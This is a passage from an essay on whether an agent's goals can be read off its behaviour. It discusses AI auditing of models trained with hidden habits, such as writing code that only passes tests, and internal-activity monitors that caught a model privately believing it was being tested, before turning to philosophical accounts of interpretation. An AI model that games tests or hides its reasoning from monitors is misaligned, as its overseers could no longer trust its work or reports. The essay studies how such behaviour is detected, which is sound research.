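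Inspecting a model's internal activity can still give the auditor the hint it lacks. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 runs when it could also see which recognisable features were active inside the model, several of which concerned AI governance. In another case, the hidden habit was writing code that only passes the tests. The active features were closely related, since they concerned the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit.

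These results don't yet show much about whether auditors can tell goals from errors. The correct answer in each case is the researchers' description of what they trained into the model, and most of these descriptions are of behaviour. An auditor who reports that a model defers to users is scored as correct, whether the model defers to please them or because it treats them as experts. To test whether auditors can tell the difference, researchers would have to train pairs of models that behave alike, one with a goal and the other with a false belief, and ask the auditor which is which. They would also need a way to confirm that training had produced the intended difference.

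Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, since narrow training of this kind changes only a small part of a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use this by comparing each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron before the retraining, which helps an auditor find the hidden behaviour. We can't make this comparison for Ana, because there is no earlier version of her that differs only in how she feels about cake.

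### Putting internal activity into words

The most direct approach would be to translate what happens inside a model into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into text. Training rewards the pair for how accurately the second copy reconstructs the numbers from the text alone.

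The method has produced useful results. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the translations showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and the researchers corroborated this by other means. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data, whereas the team without the data in the 2025 game failed.

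But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate translation. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what thoughts a snapshot encodes, so a translation can't be checked directly. If the first copy swapped "wants" and "avoids" in its descriptions, and the second copy read them in the same swapped way, the reconstruction would be just as good. A clean reversal seems unlikely, because the copies start out with the ordinary meanings of words and training gives them no particular reason to swap two of them. A gradual drift in what "wants" covers would be harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly encourage faithful explanations, and their evidence that the explanations are informative comes from separate tests.

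Researchers disagree about how much of a network they can hope to understand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely, towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful. His working hypothesis is that most neurons in even the largest models are now understandable, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

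Monitors that read a model's internal activity are becoming more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and says this trend makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy such monitors. A monitor can be useful even if it detects a suspicion or a plan only some of the time. Deciding between two accounts of what an agent wants is more demanding, because the translation of internal activity into words would have to get "wants" right in the cases where the agent's behaviour fits both accounts.

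If Cammarata is right, we might one day know what every neuron in a model responds to. Even with that white-box knowledge, we would have to label each neuron's role. A neuron that is active whenever the model considers cake could be part of a desire for cake, a resolution to avoid it or a belief about where it is.

### What a world model keeps

One way to "look inside" with a world model such as Scientist AI is to inspect the model itself to find out what its variable for Ana's goal does, which other variables it depends on, and how it affects the predictions. This might reveal that the variable called "Ana wants cake" actually tracks whether she is hungry. But it can't reveal more about Ana than the world model contains. If the model uses the explanation "she can't resist it" because it was ten bits shorter, even the most thorough inspection will only find a variable that represents that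 explanation.

The other possibility is to look inside Ana, or inside a model of her that is detailed enough to stand in for her. Coarse agent models are less suited to this because they save computation by leaving out detail. Suppose Ana hesitates for several seconds before she eats the cake on the table. That would fit a struggle with temptation better than simple enjoyment. But predicting only whether she eats the cake doesn't require representing the hesitation, so a model built for that prediction will usually omit it. Questions about her goal, however precise, can't then recover the hesitation from the model.

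A designer could have the model predict hesitations, heart rates and brain scans as well. Such data would favour one account of Ana over the other if the model also had to explain how temptation shows up in them. The model might learn this from people who say they are struggling with temptation while a machine records their pulse. But it would then depend on the same reports whose reliability was already in doubt.

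A simulation of Ana down to the neurons would keep everything, including her hesitation and its cause. But it would have no variable for her goal, so someone would have to supply a rule for inferring one. Suppose the simulation contains one process that responds to the sight of cake and pushes her towards it, and a slower one that compares the evening with her plans for the month and pushes her away. The first process usually has the stronger effect when cake is on the table, but when the cake is in the cupboard, the first is inactive and the second has nothing to counteract.

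This would settle a good deal. We would know that forgetting isn't why she leaves the cake in the cupboard, and we could predict what would happen if the cake were within reach but under a cloth. Of the two accounts we began with, "she wants to avoid cake and gives in when she sees it" looks much closer to the truth. But someone who agreed with us about every neuron could still say that the first process shows what Ana wants and that the second is a set of worries she picked up from magazines, and so serve her the cake.

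## Philosophical accounts of what makes a goal attribution true

Two people who agree about every neuron in Ana's brain can still disagree about whether she wants cake, perhaps because they disagree about what it takes for "Ana wants cake" to be true. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, usually by asking how anyone could interpret a stranger without already knowing what she means, believes or wants.

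A good account should rule out the absurd readings of Ana's behaviour, such as that she wants nothing. It is less clear how it should treat the two sensible ones. The forgetting reading is that she wants cake but thinks only of what she can see. The temptation reading is that she wants to avoid cake but gives in when she sees it.

### Quine's translators

W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only what its speakers do and what is around them. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, since nobody sees one without the other. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as before might not settle the question, because the linguist would first have to translate "the same", and different translations of that phrase could make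 the answer fit either meaning of "gavagai".

Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other, with no fact to make either one right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the thesis covers what people believe as well as what their words mean. Quine held that no fact settles even whether "Tabitha" refers to his cat or to the whole universe apart from the cat, an example found in *Reply to Bernard Williams Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*. To make the second translation work, we also change the verbs, so that "is asleep" applies to the whole universe apart from something that is asleep. The two changes cancel, like the two minus signs in the reversed decomposition, and "Tabitha is asleep" is true on exactly the same occasions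 as before.

Quine thought that the choice between translation manuals would stay open even if we knew all the physical facts. His argument therefore bears on the question that remained after we had simulated every neuron, which was whether to apply "wants" to the process that pushes Ana towards cake or to the one that pushes her away. It doesn't cover whether she forgets about the cupboard, since a detailed enough look at her brain should settle that.

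### Davidson's charity

Donald Davidson took up the problem in 1973. We can't work out what someone means by a sentence without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what her sentences mean. Suppose Ana looks at the empty table and says "there's no cake" when there is cake in the cupboard. She may mean what we would mean and be wrong, or she may use the sentence to mean that none is on the table and be right.

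Davidson's solution was to hold belief constant while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that people are mostly right and mostly consistent, and looks for translations that make them so, a method Davidson called the principle of charity. Once the meanings of many sentences are settled, the interpreter can identify occasional mistakes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, stress that he regarded charity as part of what interpretation is, not as an option, and Avramides (2025) reads him the same way in *Charity Goes Deep*. Without a background of true beliefs, we would have no reason to say that somebody had beliefs at all.

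The principle of charity easily rules out the reading on which Ana always does what she least wants. It is less help in choosing between the two sensible readings, because counting her mistakes gives a tie, as comparing regrets did. Davidson also didn't think that charity excludes weakness of will, since he had earlier defended the possibility of acting against one's better judgement.

An interpreter might also ask which reading gives Ana the better desires. Davidson wanted interpreters to see people as lovers of the good "by our own lights", but interpreters disagree about what is good. Someone who considers cake one of life's pleasures will find Ana more sensible on the forgetting reading, while someone who worries about sugar will prefer the temptation reading. Davidson said that his wider use of charity left much less indeterminacy than Quine had found. In Ana's case, it would reduce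 the indeterminacy only by letting the interpreter's taste decide between the two readings.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts with more information by supposing that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what goes on inside him and what would happen if things were different. Lewis asks how these physical facts determine what Karl wants, to the extent that anything does, rather than how we could find out what he wants. He answers that a correct interpretation must fit a set of platitudes about people, which are principles everybody already accepts. He excludes scientific discoveries from this set because he thinks that adding any would change the subject.

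He lists six, and three of them matter most for goals. The Rationalization Principle requires that what Karl does be the best option, given the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. Lewis's version of charity requires that those beliefs and desires be roughly the ones we would have had with his evidence and his upbringing. This allows for honest mistakes, and for Karl's having learned to like raw eel. The Principle of Truthfulness requires that the meanings we give his sentences fit a practice of trying to say only what is true. (The others concern grammar, the link between belief and speech, and translation between Karl's language and ours.)

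If Ana put the cake in the cupboard herself an hour ago, the principles favour different readings. Lewis lets desires change over time, which adds a third reading.

| Reading of Ana | Rationalization | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cake but forgets the cupboard | Fits, since she eats cake whenever she has it in mind | Strained, since she has good evidence that the cake is in the cupboard |
| Wants to avoid cake but gives in | Strained, since at the table she takes the option she values less | Fits, if she has a reason to avoid cake |
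| Wants cake only while she can see it | Fits at every moment | Strained, since her basic values change when somebody opens a door |

None of the three satisfies both principles. Lewis expected cases like this and called the result an indeterminacy of compromise. One of his examples is a compulsive thief with confused desires, who seems to have much in common with Ana at the table. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

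According to *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), the interpretation of a person also depends on other people. Suppose that in a mass-produced calculator, a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17. If a factory defect gives this state unusual effects in one calculator, we would still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in calculators of this model. Similarly, one of Ana's brain states may be a desire to avoid cake because of what such states do in most people, even if it doesn't do that in her.

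According to Lewis, facts about other people, such as Ben, are part of what makes the claim about Ana true, and not only evidence for it. His account could favour the temptation reading if the slow, planning process usually prevails in most people. But in many people the sight of cake also overrides that process, and it isn't obvious whether to compare Ana with all humans or only with people who diet. When the best schemes of interpretation tie, Lewis says that the person's attitudes are indeterminate. We may then ascribe only what the schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them ascribes. In the second case, Ana both wants cake and wants to avoid it.

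### Natural and gerrymandered goals

By 1983 Lewis had come to think that far too many interpretations make a person's beliefs and desires fit their actions. He showed this by swapping possible worlds. Suppose Ana will never again hear from a distant cousin, and two worlds are the same in everything she will ever see or do, differing only in whether the cousin is well.

| | Ordinary reading: probability | Ordinary reading: value | Swapped reading: probability | Swapped reading: value |
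|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin is well | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cousin is ill | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |

The expected value is 9 on both readings. If we make the same swap in every pair of worlds like this one, all of Ana's options keep their expected values, so both readings fit whatever she does. But on the swapped reading, she believes that her cousin is ill and is glad of it. (*Representational scepticism* develops a related argument by Lewis into what it calls the bubble puzzle.)

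Charity should exclude the swapped reading, since Ana has no reason to believe or want such things. But Lewis thought charity can exclude such readings in general only if some properties are more natural than others, independently of how anyone thinks or talks. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green until 2030 and blue afterwards. In Lewis's own example, we should interpret a person as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. He counted this preference for natural properties as part of what makes an interpretation correct. A person could have the second desire, but only by doing or saying something special.

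Lewis counted a property as more natural the shorter its definition is in a language whose basic terms stand for perfectly natural properties, which he expected physicists to discover (Williams 2011, *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*). This looks like a simplicity prior, and Williams argues that Lewis's preference for natural meanings comes down to a preference for simple theories. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues against the usual interpretation of the role Lewis gave naturalness.

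Unlike the simplicity prior in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which measures the planner and the reward function together, Lewis's measure applies only to what Ana supposedly wants. Like Kosoy's rule, it therefore counts heavily against the goal of doing exactly what she does.

Lewis also answers the question of which language to use, by holding that nature privileges one vocabulary. For him, being the correct interpretation consists in best satisfying all the constraints, whereas an explanation favoured by a prior may still be false.

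The drawback is that somebody would have to define cake in the vocabulary of physics. Williams admits that he has no idea how to do this even for shoes, string or sealing wax. He considers using English as the privileged language instead, but that would be arbitrary and would lead us to misinterpret speakers of other languages. For example, if French speakers used "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than our green, we would wrongly conclude that they meant green.

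Even a perfect measure of naturalness wouldn't help much with Ana, because both sensible readings are about cake, cupboards and seeing things, and wanting to avoid cake differs from wanting to eat it only by a negation.

### The most reasonable interpretation

Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) builds on Lewis with a three-layer account of representation. Perception and action come first, and what they represent depends on their causes and functions. For example, a visual state may represent something round because its function is to respond to round things. Beliefs and desires come second. An agent has the beliefs and desires that make her inner states most rational, given what she has perceived. The meanings of words come third and depend on the beliefs and desires that people conventionally use those words to express.

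In this version naturalness isn't a separate requirement. Williams (2021) argues in *Reply to Critics* that bizarre properties don't feature in good explanations, so someone who drew conclusions about them would be responding badly to her evidence. An interpretation that gives her such thoughts makes her less reasonable than the ordinary one does, and is therefore wrong. The correct interpretation can still give her false beliefs. In one of his examples, Sally sees red balls turn upwards and infers that all red balls do, when in fact a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet. Her belief is false but justified, and we should still interpret her as thinking about redness.

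Williams's test can favour either reading of Ana's behaviour, depending on facts about her history that a record of her evenings with cake might not include. If a doctor has told her to give up sugar, she has a strong reason to avoid cake. On the temptation reading, she responds to that reason in what she wants, though not always in what she does. If instead she has no reason to avoid cake, and a flatmate put it in the cupboard while she was out, she may not know it is there, so the forgetting reading hardly makes her unreasonable at all.

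But if the doctor has warned her and she also put the cake away herself, she fails to respond to some reason on either reading. Deciding which reading makes her more rational would require comparing forgetfulness with weakness of will. A test that favours the more rational reading could also overstate Ana's rationality, since many people want things they have an excellent reason to avoid.

### Dennett's patterns

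Dennett instead judges a goal attribution by how well it predicts behaviour. The main example in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars, each ten dots wide, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are changed, describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, takes little more than 90 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

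Dennett regards beliefs and desires as patterns of this kind in what people do. They needn't correspond to separate parts of the brain. To illustrate this, he makes similar bars with a different program, which scatters dots around five centres and then repeatedly gives small groups of neighbouring dots the colour that most of them have. The program doesn't specify where the bars' edges should be, but the bars are there and we can use them to describe the picture.

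Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a compact account of what Ella believes and wants. Their predictions usually agree, but when they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and each treats their own failures as noise. If neither account does better in the long run, Dennett thinks that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of what Ella believes and wants. He thinks this can hold even when they disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life.

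Davidson thought such disagreements were harmless, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. That comparison fits the reversed decomposition, which mostly changes the notation, but not Brown and Jones, whose predictions differ. Ana's readings are closer to a case Dennett describes in a footnote, in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but think it is running different programs. Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. By the same reasoning, if the two readings of Ana predict equally well and are about equally short, both accurately describe a real pattern.

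This doesn't make every reading acceptable. Someone might insist that a woman who has shot herself wanted to live. They could say she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, then invent a fantasy to explain the mistake. Each new excuse lengthens the description, until it no longer captures a pattern. A new test, such as putting the cake within reach but under a cloth, might also favour one reading of Ana over the other.

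Armstrong agrees that the division into a planner and a reward function is a stance and not a natural fact about the world, but he wants to satisfy people's preferences. A baker forecasting sales could use whichever reading of Ana is more convenient. A household robot can't choose by convenience, because the readings imply opposite actions. Telling the robot to choose the reading that best serves Ana doesn't help, since what serves her depends on what she wants, so Armstrong relies on normative assumptions.

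### Causal roles and evolved functions

Jerry Fodor, a realist about desire, held that beliefs and desires are real structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language, and that a structure counts as a desire because of its causal role. On this view, the pattern that Dennett finds in noisy behaviour would be a rough view of a much cleaner process inside Ana. If her brain contained a sentence meaning "I eat cake" in the role of a desire, she would want cake, however well another description predicted her behaviour.

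One attraction of this view is that it can distinguish agents with the same policy, such as the two programs for Alice's poker hand. Williams doesn't follow Fodor, but he also thinks that inner workings matter. He describes a creature that has the same conscious experiences as Sally and does everything she does, but chooses its actions from a gigantic lookup table. He thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster and have none of Sally's rich beliefs and desires. If he is right, an agent's policy doesn't determine whether it has a goal, let alone which one.

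Ruth Millikan, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1984, appeals to history. A heart is for pumping blood because hearts that did so helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. A heart that has stopped still has that function. Similarly, according to Millikan, evolution and learning give a desire the function of helping to bring something about, and that thing is what the desire is for. This explains how someone can want a thing and consistently fail to get it, even though a person who predicts their behaviour well might see only the failure.

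Critics object that history can fail to settle what a desire is for. An appetite for sweet things presumably spread because it got our ancestors calories, so Ana's craving might be for cake, for sweetness or for energy. Some people also find it hard to believe that history matters as much as these accounts imply. On Millikan's account, a duplicate of Ana that formed by chance would eat the cake on the table without wanting it, because it would have no history. Williams, who uses functions only for the bottom layer of his account, considers an exact duplicate of Sally that forms by chance in a lifeless universe. He concludes that its experiences don't represent anything because it has no history, though he admits that it takes effort to resist the opposite view.

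For the real Ana, both realist accounts would rule out the forgetting reading if the simulation of her brain shows a conflict and no forgetting. But they don't clearly select the temptation reading. The quick process that responds to the sight of cake and the slow one that considers her plans for the month both have the causal role of a desire, and both probably have evolved functions too. A realist can say that Ana has two desires with definite and opposite contents. Neither account determines which of them is *her* goal, because both are accounts of what each state is about.

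### Perhaps there is no single reward function

People may not have the pre-existing goals that these accounts try to identify. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. In their description, someone evaluates her options in several ways, weighs these evaluations against one another if she can, and then decides.

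Suppose Ana rates cake 8 for pleasure and 2 for health, and fruit 3 for pleasure and 7 for health. If seeing the cake leads her to put 60% of the weight on pleasure and 40% on health, cake scores 5.6 and fruit 4.6. If she reverses those weights when the cake is out of sight, cake scores 4.4 and fruit 5.4. Her ratings stay the same, but she weighs pleasure against health differently. If she has no settled way of weighing them, there is no settled preference between cake and fruit to discover.

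Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who could stay in a democratic country at serious risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to emigrate, and for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, which implies that she either prefers one or is indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that utility functions are approximations at best.

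This doesn't contradict Theorem 1. None of the reward functions that fit Ana's policy need correspond to anything she would recognise as her reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want machines to learn from behaviour. They suggest replacing the simplicity prior with the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The assumption rules out people who deliberately do the opposite of what they want. But it fits both readings of Ana, because forgetting a cupboard saves attention and acting on a habit saves planning.

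Their proposal also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, which would favour the temptation reading if Ana resolves to avoid cake whenever she thinks it over. That is often wise, but careful thought isn't always the better guide. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn decides, after much reflection, that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He can't do it, and most readers think his impulse shows what he cares about better than his reflection does.

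### Absurd readings and ordinary disputes

A follower of Lewis could say that the absurd readings prove only the obvious point that interpretation has constraints. If these constraints are part of what "want" means, someone who says that Ana deliberately plans her commute but wants nothing is no longer talking about desires, so he isn't offering a rival theory of hers. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from Theorem 1 that one goal is as correct as another. It is less useful to a designer, who has to build those constraints into a machine that lacks them.

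Lewis's view is also hard to test, because he is confident that there is always another constraint to find and would respond to any counterexample by looking for it. That is reasonable when somebody suggests that "Tabitha" refers to everything in the universe except a cat, because we are surer that this is wrong than we are of any theory of reference. We are not that sure in Ana's case. People who share all the platitudes about belief and desire still disagree about whether their friends are weak-willed or simply like cake.

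The best defence of a single answer is that such disputes look hopeless only because the examples leave out so much detail. Suppose Ana hides the cake in the cupboard, asks her flatmate to keep the key, and is pleased the next morning that she left it alone. The forgetting reading would need a separate ad hoc explanation for each of these facts, as with the bullets and the chocolates. Most real disputes come with such details, and people often reach agreement.

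More detail can also reveal a conflict. Suppose Ana locks the cake away every Sunday and breaks the lock every Wednesday. On both days she has thought about it, remembers where the cake is, and says she is doing what she really wants. For Lewis this would be another indeterminacy of compromise, and for Dennett there might be two real patterns. Fodor and Millikan could find two desires. A robot deciding whether to mend the lock could accept any of these descriptions, but someone would still have to tell it whether to follow what Ana wants on Sunday or what she wants on Wednesday.
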